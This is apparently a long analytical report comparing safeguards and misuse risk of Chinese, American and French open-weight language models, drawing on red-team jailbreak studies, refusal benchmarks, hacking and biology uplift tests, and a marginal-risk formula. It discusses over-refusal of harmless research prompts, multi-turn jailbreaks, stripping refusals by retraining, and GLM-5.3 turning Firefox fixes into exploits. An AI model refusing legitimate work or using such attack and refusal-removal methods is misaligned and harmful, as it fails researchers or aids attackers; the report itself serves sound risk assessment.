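Cisco, which had jailbroken R1 on every request, published a better comparison in November 2025. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley et al., 2025) tested eight open-weight models from the United States, China and France. Cisco sent each model 1,024 single messages. Another AI model then pursued harmful goals in conversations of about five to ten exchanges, changing its approach as the target replied.

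| Model | Developer | Country | Success rate, single messages | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | France | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | US | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | China | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | China | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | US | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | China | 7.4% | 48.4% |
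| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | US | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | US | 15.3% | 25.9% |

In conversations, the attacks succeeded 71% of the time on average against the Chinese models and 52% against the American ones. That difference is weak evidence, because the three Chinese models would rank at least this badly against the four American ones about 31% of the time if country made no difference. On single messages, the averages were 13% and 11%. Success rates differ much more within each country than between the two countries, and the worst model tested was French.

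The developers' own statements about safety fit the results somewhat better. Chang and colleagues noted that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not discussed safety or security in their technical reports, and attacks on their models succeeded in 80% to 93% of conversations. Z.ai had tested GLM-4.5 on safety benchmarks and acknowledged "room for improvement", and its model did far better than the other two Chinese ones. Meta had described some precautions but left much of the safety work to companies that build on Llama, and Llama did almost as badly as Mistral's model. This pattern supports the explanation based on safety training, though a technical report is only a rough guide to what a company spent on safety, and the Cisco team already knew the results when it looked for reasons.

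The test has other weaknesses. Gemma 3 1B is tiny, and a model that can't keep track of a long conversation can appear to resist. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, conducted and graded the conversations. Cisco reported 499 conversations across all the models, or about 62 each if it divided them evenly. That would be enough to distinguish DeepSeek V3.1's result from gpt-oss's, but not GLM-4.5-Air's from gpt-oss's.

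OpenAI's gpt-oss also resisted jailbreaks well in CAISI's 2025 test, even though it comes without filters, so missing filters alone can't explain DeepSeek's results. But Z.ai's model came close to gpt-oss on both of Cisco's measures, so American developers aren't the only ones whose open-weight models refuse harmful requests well.

### Nvidia's open model against Kimi and DeepSeek

The models in Cisco's test are now old. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from Superagent.sh, compares more recent ones. Nemotron 3 Ultra is a large open-weight model from the American chip company Nvidia. The study also included Claude Opus 4.8.

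On public benchmarks, Kimi and Nemotron were about level with Claude. DeepSeek V4 Pro was well behind, refusing only 70.5% of direct requests from HarmBench. FAR.AI had found that V4 Pro refused every direct request about the most extreme harms, so its high score in that test seems partly due to the choice of topics.

Fixed public tests can also rank models in a misleading order. In his audit of Kimi K3, Agarwal tested models on a fixed set of adversarial requests, where lower scores are better. DeepSeek V4 Pro did best with 0.03, K3 and GPT-4o both scored 0.05, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst with 0.20. But FAR.AI jailbroke V4 Pro almost every time with attacks that were not in any fixed public test set.

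The second half of Ubicloud's study is more informative. An AI agent invented new attacks for each model, tried them, and kept what worked. Of 24 attempts per model to get harmful content, with and without jailbreaks, 2 succeeded against Anthropic's Claude, 10 against Nvidia's Nemotron, 11 against Moonshot's Kimi and 18 against DeepSeek. The numbers are small and the attacks differed from model to model, but Nemotron's result was clearly closer to Kimi's than to Claude's, even though Nvidia and Anthropic are both American and Moonshot is Chinese.

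The study counted an attack as successful even if the harmful content appeared only in the model's written reasoning. Nemotron sometimes refused in its final answer after working through the forbidden chemistry in its reasoning. A company that hosts the model could hide the reasoning from its customers, but someone who self-hosts it can read the reasoning too.

### How much the Chinese models differ

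Chinese models differ from one another in how they handle biology prompts, which is evidence against country being the main cause of the weakness. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about biological research, from harmless to potentially dangerous, and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. It also asked each model 15 questions that any model should refuse.

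The project's public results, *RefusalBench*, now cover 22 models. These are the open-weight models from the best-known developers. The first percentage column is each model's refusal rate on harmless prompts plus its published score for telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

| Model | Country | Refused, clearly dangerous | Refused, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 100% | 91% |
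| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 93% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | US | 89% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | China | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | China | 48% | 3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 14% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 1% | 0% |

Two models from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, refused 72% and 80% of the clearly dangerous prompts. Refusal rates for the Chinese models therefore cover the whole range, and rates for the American models cover nearly all of it. Closed models also vary, and one of them, Amazon's Nova Pro, refused only 9% of these prompts.

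Fifteen questions is a small set, even with five attempts at each, and one result looks odd. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42% of the potentially dangerous research prompts but only about 10% of the clearly dangerous ones. A grading or hosting problem seems likelier than a real tendency to refuse clearly dangerous prompts less often. But no plausible error of this kind would make DeepSeek's models and GLM-5 look alike.

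DeepSeek does poorly in nearly all these comparisons. It was also the first Chinese developer to become famous, so outsiders have tested it more than the others. Much of what people believe about the safeguards of "Chinese models" is therefore based on evidence about DeepSeek.

### How much the filters explain

Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything in RefusalBench, including 91% of the harmless prompts. But CAISI ran K2.6 without any filter and found that it answered more sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2. The most likely explanation is that a filter on the hosting service, rather than the model, produced many of the refusals in RefusalBench.

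Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 shows how large this effect can be. On another company's servers, with no filter, K3 refused 86.5% of unsafe requests and 4% of harmless ones. On Moonshot's own service, it refused 98% of unsafe requests and 70% of harmless ones. The two setups also differed in their reasoning settings, but Moonshot's service returned nothing for 93% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions, which points to a filter rather than refusals by the model. *Evaluating calibrated refusal* (2026), a study of AI agents in biotechnology, also found that providers' filters were the most common cause of refusals.

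Filters can help a Chinese developer as much as an American one. DeepSeek's filter for R1 stopped most jailbreaks in the company's own test. According to the Ubicloud study, Anthropic's filters did about as well in a different test, cutting the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The study attributes most of the gap between Claude and the open models to such filters, but presents this as an interpretation because it never tested Claude without them.

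That interpretation is probably too strong outside biology. In their tests of closed American models, Conley and Chang found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 25% against GPT-5.4, 73% against Gemini 3 Pro and 88% against a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Many of the requests involved subjects such as hate speech and profanity, which the biological filters that Anthropic has described would not have caught, so Claude's low rate must come largely from its training. Grok, though closed and American, did worse than DeepSeek V3.1 did in Cisco's earlier test, although Cisco changed its questions between the two tests.

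Safety training therefore explains most of the differences between models run under the same conditions, and filters explain much of the remaining gap on the most dangerous subjects. A developer's country explains little by itself, but it could matter indirectly because governments can influence how much care developers take. Adler worried that American law doesn't apply to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek is subject to Chinese law. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware, AsiaOne reported.

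### The argument that refusals hardly matter

All these comparisons measure refusals in unmodified models. Removing a model's refusals, which CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, also calls "abliteration", takes few resources and is widely practised. Anyone who does it can share the altered copy, so the next attacker needs no skill. On this argument, the number of Anthropic's 24 questions that an open-weight model refused matters little, because an attacker can get a copy that refuses almost none.

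In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI tested how far retraining could weaken models' safeguards. They retrained a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, along with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers retrain. Before retraining, all four refused nearly every request on a public test. The test also scored how specific and convincing the harmful answers were. No model scored above 6% before retraining, and all four scored above 80% afterward. The safety measures that the American companies had added to their retraining services did not prevent the attack.

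The three companies have since replaced those models, and the 2025 result does not show whether customers could do the same to the current ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have added the output filter that Murphy and colleagues recommended, or stopped letting customers retrain their best models. The researchers did not expect a simple filter to stop more sophisticated attacks. The R1 weights that people downloaded in 2025 are still as easy to retrain as they were then.

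*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) warns that some models may hold up legitimate research by refusing harmless scientific questions, while others freely give out high-risk information. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the harmless prompts in RefusalBench. If attackers can remove an open-weight model's refusals while honest scientists put up with them, training the model this strictly mostly hinders the scientists.

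### What refusals still do

This argument is right about a competent, determined group. It is much weaker for everybody else.

Most people who misuse a model will not look for an altered copy, let alone make one. Some ask on impulse, and others are curious or angry and have no plan. Refusing them is useful even if an expert could get around the refusal. A model can also refuse dangerous requests without turning away many honest users. Without a filter, K3 refused most unsafe requests and only 4% of harmless ones, and Nvidia's two models refused about nine in ten clearly dangerous biology prompts and almost no harmless ones. Anthropic chose to have Claude refuse many biology requests, and open-weight developers do not have to do the same.

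Hosting also provides some protection against misuse. Few people have the hardware to run K3, so the great majority of people using a model of that size must be using a copy hosted by someone else. They can't alter its weights, and the host can close their accounts if they keep trying jailbreaks. This protection is much weaker for small models, which run on an ordinary computer, but small models are also less capable.

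A host can add the filters that a download lacks. Moonshot's example shows that this works, but also that a crude filter can make a model nearly useless for biology. Some hosts won't add filters. For example, the copy of K3 that Agarwal tested on another company's servers had none. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, Moonshot already uses K3's licence to impose commercial terms on companies that sell access to the model, and it could require them to screen dangerous requests in the same way. Such a term would not stop a criminal, but legitimate hosts would have a reason to comply.

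Removing refusals can also damage a model. One of the altered R1 versions that Murphy and colleagues made refused only 1.7% of requests and scored even higher for harmfulness than the version they reported. When they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers were much worse. Other versions kept giving detailed answers, so an attacker can avoid the damage, but a careless one might not notice it.

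Refusals in open-weight models are worth having because they reduce casual misuse and misuse of hosted copies, and DeepSeek deserves criticism for neglecting them. But they provide very little protection against a skilled group with the necessary hardware, and this is also true of refusals in American open-weight models.

### Taking the knowledge out

A developer can do more against determined attackers by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, because removing a model's refusals can't give it knowledge it never had.

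Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed during development that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced the improvement to security material in the data for an intermediate stage of training, and to security tasks in the later stage where the model learns by trial and error. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

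To measure the effect, Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. For each task, the model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code the model supplied, with the usual defences switched on.

Moonshot has not published the test, but it appears to have been small. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81.0% and the older K3 33.3%. Constantin reported a fourth score, 85.7% for DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash. These percentages match 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks solved out of 21, though a multiple of 21 would also fit. If there were 21 tasks, the released version solved two fewer than the version without the cuts. Even if the two versions' results differed on only two tasks, two equally skilled models would have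 an even chance of the same model solving both and the other neither. Moonshot may well have reduced the model's hacking ability, but this result would be very weak evidence of it.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By its own figures, the released model scored slightly below V4.1-Flash, and the uncut version would have scored slightly above it. Maier rightly points out that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models, and that 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, especially those who maintain old software that nobody else inspects.

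It is unclear how well the cuts would survive if someone retrained the model on hacking material. The best evidence that such removal lasts is the biology experiment Casper described, but its result may not carry over to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot built the model on top of K3, and the cuts Maier describes began only at the intermediate stage, so the model may have learned a good deal about security before then. Hacking also draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept, so an attacker would be adding specialist practice to a model that already programs very well.

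The question may not matter much for K3.1 Pro. The uncut version did only slightly better than the cut one on Moonshot's test, and it is a reasonable guide to what an attacker could recover by reversing Moonshot's work.

Data removal looks more promising in biology, where the most dangerous material is more specialised and a developer could leave much of it out without making the model a worse programmer. Agarwal gave K3 a public multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could help with weapons, and it got 88.9% right, compared with 86.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 85.0% for GPT-4o. The result shows that K3 learned this material, though answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than making a pathogen. The cuts Moonshot announced for K3.1 Pro covered only hacking.

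## Whether a compliant model gives an attacker real help

Even if a model complies with every request in a test, its answers can be wrong, leave out the hard part, or repeat what the attacker could have found with a search engine. Long procedures are especially easy to get wrong. If a procedure has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, all 20 will be right only about 36% of the time. A grader who checks only for compliance would pass nearly all of those replies, including the ones with errors.

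A model's mistakes set a hacker back much less than they set back someone in a laboratory. A hacker can usually find out within minutes whether a piece of code works and, if it doesn't, ask the model for another version. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of working and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. A failed biology experiment can take days or weeks and use up materials, and the result often doesn't show which step went wrong. A mediocre model could therefore give real help with hacking even if it gave almost none with a pathogen.

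FAR.AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro kept nearly all its ability when jailbroken, although a jailbreak could make a model less capable. How much a model that keeps its ability can help an attacker depends mainly on how capable it was before the jailbreak.

### Exploits and simulated break-ins

CAISI's most useful hacking results come from ExploitBench, the benchmark about Chrome's V8 engine. The full version has 41 tasks. In each one, the model gets a patch that fixes the flaw it has to exploit, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It can earn up to 16 achievements per task, which range from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the percentage of available achievements the model earns across all tasks.

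CAISI also used CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles of the kind that security contests use. These are the scores, with the American models' filters off:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 scored a little over half as high as Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, but about four fifths as high on the puzzles. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the puzzles but was far behind it at building exploits. Hacking involves several skills, and the size of the gap between Chinese and American models depends on which skill a test measures.

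Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the best closed models. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2% in the joint British and American evaluation, while leading US models, which the study did not name, averaged 76.2%. That average is well above the 57.2% CAISI had published for Mythos Preview two weeks earlier. GLM-5.2's score rose only from 21.4% to 24% between the two publications, so a change in the set-up probably explains little of the difference, and the unnamed group presumably included models stronger than Mythos Preview.

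K3 earned its 32.2% score entirely from the earlier stages of an attack, because it did not manage to run code of its choice in any of the 41 tasks. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. Partial progress like this could save an expert time, but a novice could not finish the exploit.

K3 also attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The two institutes estimated that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI reported that K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. The two most reliable closed models finished the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts, while K3 finished it once.

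K3 could therefore attack a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack. A real company would be harder to attack. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and nothing happened when the model did something that would normally set off an alarm. Its designers had also made sure there was a route through it.

### GLM-5.3 and working attacks on Firefox

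The evidence of real help is much stronger for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot, by contrast, cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training two months after the GLM-5.3 announcement.

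Outside testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 had improved greatly, but not that it had caught up. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This result doesn't show how reliably it completed those three.

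Epoch AI's Firefox experiment is more convincing because it produced working attacks on a real browser. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim.

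The published fixes pointed GLM-5.3 to the flaws, so the experiment does not show that it could have found them on its own. It is also unclear how well someone with no security training could have directed the model. But many criminals can afford $1,000, and a working exploit for a popular browser is real help to an attacker.

In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, but its claim about GLM-5.3's capability fits what Epoch AI and Irregular found. A high attack success rate therefore matters much more for GLM-5.3 than it did for R1, which could give an attacker little help.

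### How CAISI measures a lag in months

Many people summarise these results as the number of months Chinese models are behind. CAISI's best-known estimate is that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI adapted its method from item response theory, which researchers developed for analysing exam results. It treats each AI model as a student with a single level of ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is

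p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of completing it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. It put V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The lag is the time since the best American models were at V4 Pro's level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

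CAISI reports a margin of error of 28 points in either direction for V4 Pro. If GPT-5 also stood at about 800, the American frontier gained nearly 60 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 28 points is about half a month of progress. The choice of benchmarks matters far more, since V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the ones DeepSeek selected.

CAISI has the better case in that dispute. In science and mathematics, V4 Pro was within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 on every test. Most of the gap came from three other tests:

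| Test | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |

CAISI had kept PortBench private, and the abstract reasoning tasks were not public either, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained its model on them. But another equally reasonable set of tests could have produced a different lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, for example, puts the average overall lag of open models since January 2026 at four months.

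The eight-month figure is also a poor guide to hacking ability. Hacking was only one of the five subjects tested, and it had a single benchmark. CAISI ran V4 Pro on part of that benchmark and used its statistical model to estimate the full score. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is doubtful for V4 Pro because it is nearly level in mathematics but far behind in hacking.

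### The lag in hacking

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking alone range from four months to a little over seven. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and on the same simulated network attack later used to test K3. Then, in October 2026, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to estimate the lag for GLM-5.3.

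| Tester | Model | What the tester measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Network attack | More than 7 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

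CAISI compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, but did not state a lag in months.

Both Chinese models that UK AISI tested were further behind on the long network attack than on short tasks. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because the result comes from fewer tests. It also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it was bad at carrying out a long plan. UK AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not try hard to maximize their performance.

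GLM-5.3's lag looks longer than GLM-5.2's, even though GLM-5.3 is better at hacking. The difference may come from the methods used to estimate the lags. It may also mean that open models had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. An open model that beats February's closed models but not April's looks further behind the later it is released. UK AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

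It is still debatable whether GLM-5.3 has capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so a lag of six or seven months would put it level with models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues nevertheless wrote that models with similar capabilities had "now arrived". An index averages many skills, so a model could be well behind Mythos Preview overall and still build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview does. For someone deciding how quickly to patch a browser, GLM-5.3's ability to build such exploits matters more than its average.

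Measuring the lag in months also leaves out price. At the developers' own prices, one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could try V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model fails by chance, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

Refusals barely hindered UK AISI's testing. V4 Pro sometimes refused a short task, usually one that required working out what a finished program does, and the testers repeated the request until it complied.

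### Planning a biological attack

In biology, evaluators can question a model, have people write a plan with its help, or have people use it while doing laboratory work. Results from the first two kinds of test do not reliably predict results from the third.

Models have become very good at answering questions. Anthropic's 2025 account of biological risk reports that, within a year, Claude went from scoring below leading experts to comfortably above them on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, in which the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

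Planning trials come closer to measuring a real threat because they test what a person can do with a model. In 2025, Anthropic reported several controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only basic internet resources, and the other could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans using detailed criteria.

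The participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher, and their plans contained far fewer mistakes that would have ruined the attempt. A 2023 experiment with a similar design found no statistically significant difference between people with AI and people with only the internet. Anthropic attributes the change to better models, which is plausible, but the two experiments also had different participants and graders.

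This design measures uplift compared with internet access alone. Removing Claude's safeguards makes the trials more relevant to open models, because an attacker who self-hosts a model can remove its refusals too. But Anthropic tested only Claude, so the trials provide no direct evidence about any Chinese model.

### Working in a laboratory

An attacker with a good written plan still has much to do before producing a pathogen. A quiz question describes the problem, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it well enough for the model to help. Some skills are hard to put into words, such as recognising from a slight change in appearance that a reaction is ready. The attacker also has to obtain materials and keep going after repeated failures.

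In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people, some of whom had Claude while the others had only the internet. It found no evidence that Claude helped, but with so few people a null result was almost inevitable. If there were four people in each group, the usual significance test would have detected a difference on a task only if everyone with Claude had succeeded and everyone without it had failed.

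Both groups also did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to improve the results. Anthropic concluded that unwritten laboratory skill might be less of an obstacle than many experts believe. However, the tasks were fairly basic, so the results don't show that a novice could manage difficult ones.

Active Site, a research organisation, ran a much larger randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Participants attempted tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic code. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core of the work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. So few people in either group finished that the results don't rule out AI doubling the completion rate.

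The trials suggest that by 2025 the best models could help a novice write a much better plan, but nobody had shown that they could help a novice do the laboratory work. This counts against treating every compliant answer about a pathogen as a step towards an attack. The trials are weaker evidence about 2026, because models have improved a great deal since then.

### What the biology trials imply for Chinese models

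Anthropic considered R1 too weak in biology to matter much, but newer Chinese models are far more capable. The non-profit SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the biology tasks that could serve peaceful or harmful purposes.

GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so a model a few months behind it would be well past the level of Opus 4, which came out in May 2025 and improved people's plans in Anthropic's trials. GLM-5.2 could therefore probably give a novice similar help with planning. This is an inference from test scores, and a trial with GLM-5.2 itself would be much better evidence. Such a trial would be easy to set up, since researchers can download the model and remove its refusals without Z.ai's permission.

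Help for trained scientists is a separate concern. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It said it could no longer give that assurance about its current models, which it had restricted from answering a wider range of biology questions. If Chinese developers stay less than a year behind, they will soon release models that Anthropic would have the same doubts about.

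### What Anthropic can see on its own service

The same September document, Anthropic's third report on misuse since March 2025, describes real users between December 2025 and August 2026. They include spyware makers, state-sponsored propaganda groups and people whose research could have led to biological weapons. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked all the malicious activity it identified and shared information with governments and other companies.

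In one case, a user wanted help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The research would have changed how easily the virus spreads and how well it escapes the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The company acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines and treatments, so the user may have been an ordinary scientist.

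Anthropic can also notice some influence campaigns while someone is preparing them on Claude, before the posts appear and a social media company can see them. It found nine influence campaigns, some of which had used hundreds of fake social media accounts to spread the same political message.

Every request to a hosted model passes through the host's computers, so the host can connect a harmless-looking question to earlier ones from the same account and use what it learns to improve its filters. But it can't see what a banned user does elsewhere. The chikungunya applicant could have made the same request to a downloaded model without Anthropic knowing.

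Anthropic described its cases as the most notable and novel it had found, so they show what kinds of misuse occur, but not how common misuse is or what share of it Anthropic catches.

### Misuse of Chinese open models

A consultant at the security firm GuidePoint told Axios in June 2026 that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, and that some had got the model to explain how to get around its own limits. This shows that people want to misuse the model, but it isn't evidence of an attack, and hackers have reasons to boast.

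The break-ins at South Korean banks that the two House committees cited are more serious. But even if the attacker used a tool running on a DeepSeek model, that doesn't show how much the model contributed. A skilled attacker might have broken in with ordinary tools. The DeepSeek-based tool may also have used DeepSeek's own service rather than a downloaded copy of the model.

Investigators will usually find it hard to connect an attack to a self-hosted model. The prompts and answers stay on the attacker's own or rented machines, so no AI company has a record of them. The victim sees only the result, such as a phishing email or malicious code, and it rarely shows whether a model was involved or which one. An investigator might learn more by seizing the attacker's computer or finding a tool the attacker left behind, but most attackers are never caught.

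Unequal detection can greatly distort the record of attacks. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with a closed model and 100 with self-hosted copies of an open one. The closed model's host detects 30 of the first group, and investigators identify the model in two of the second. The record would then contain 15 times as many attacks with the closed model, although the true numbers were equal. A low count of attacks with Chinese open models is therefore weak evidence that they are safe. It also isn't evidence that they are dangerous, so claims of widespread hidden misuse need other support.

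Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, expects such misuse to grow. He argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 removed a serious obstacle for attackers, who could now run capable hacking agents for long periods without a company watching. He predicted that criminals would sell access to open models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

If he is right, attackers would no longer need the hardware or the skill to run a large model themselves. But a criminal service would also handle many customers' requests in one place, and police who seized its servers might find records that attackers running their own copies wouldn't leave.

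## What Chinese models add when other open models exist

GLM-5.3 can give a hacker real help, but its release makes attacks more likely to succeed only if the hacker would otherwise have used something less helpful. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* bases its marginal-risk argument on this comparison.

### A formula for marginal uplift

Suppose attackers make N attempts at some kind of attack, one each. A share q of them can get a new model to comply, and their attempts succeed with probability p_new. The others use the best alternative and succeed with probability p_alt. The expected number of successful attacks is

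N × [q × p_new + (1 − q) × p_alt]

Without the new model, everyone would use the alternative and N × p_alt attacks would succeed. The difference is what the new model adds:

N × q × (p_new − p_alt)

If p_new is no higher than p_alt, attackers have no reason to switch and the new model adds nothing.

Refusals and filters appear in this formula only through q. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works differently, because it lowers p_new.

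As an example with invented numbers, suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, which succeed 4% of the time with the new model and 3% of the time with the alternative. If 95% of attackers get past the new model's weak safeguards and the rest use the alternative, 39.5 attacks succeed, which is 9.5 more than if only the alternative existed. If better safeguards cut that share to 60%, 36 attacks succeed, which is 6 more. The better safeguards therefore prevent 3.5 successful attacks, but they would prevent none if the alternative also had a 4% success rate.

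Published attack success rates are measured per request, so they don't estimate q, which is measured per attacker. An attacker can keep trying or copy a jailbreak that someone else has posted. For a skilled group that self-hosts a model and can remove its refusals, q is close to 1 whatever the tests found. A cut to 60% is more plausible for casual users and for copies that a company hosts.

The formula also assumes the new model doesn't change the number of attempts. If its release led another 100 people to try, they would add about four successes in the example with weak safeguards.

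Nobody knows the real probabilities, though some researchers have tried to estimate them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small company into risk factors, and estimates each factor without AI and with every attacker making full use of AI. The paper calls the difference "marginal risk", but the difference is uplift because the baseline is a world without AI.

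### The choice of baseline

The same hypothetical model can look dangerous or harmless depending on the alternative. In this table, its own success rate stays at 4%, and, as before, 95% of attackers get past weak safeguards and 60% get past strong ones.

| Baseline | Success rate with the alternative | Attacks added, weak safeguards | Attacks added, strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 28.5 | 18 |
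| Best non-Chinese open model | 2% | 19 | 12 |
| Best other Chinese open model | 3% | 9.5 | 6 |
| Jailbroken closed model | 5% | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that every attacker can jailbreak the closed model and keep an account. If only one in ten can, and the rest use the other Chinese model instead, the new model with weak safeguards still adds about 8.6 successes. Closed models therefore matter to the baseline only if they are easy to jailbreak. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to jailbreak, but the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were not.

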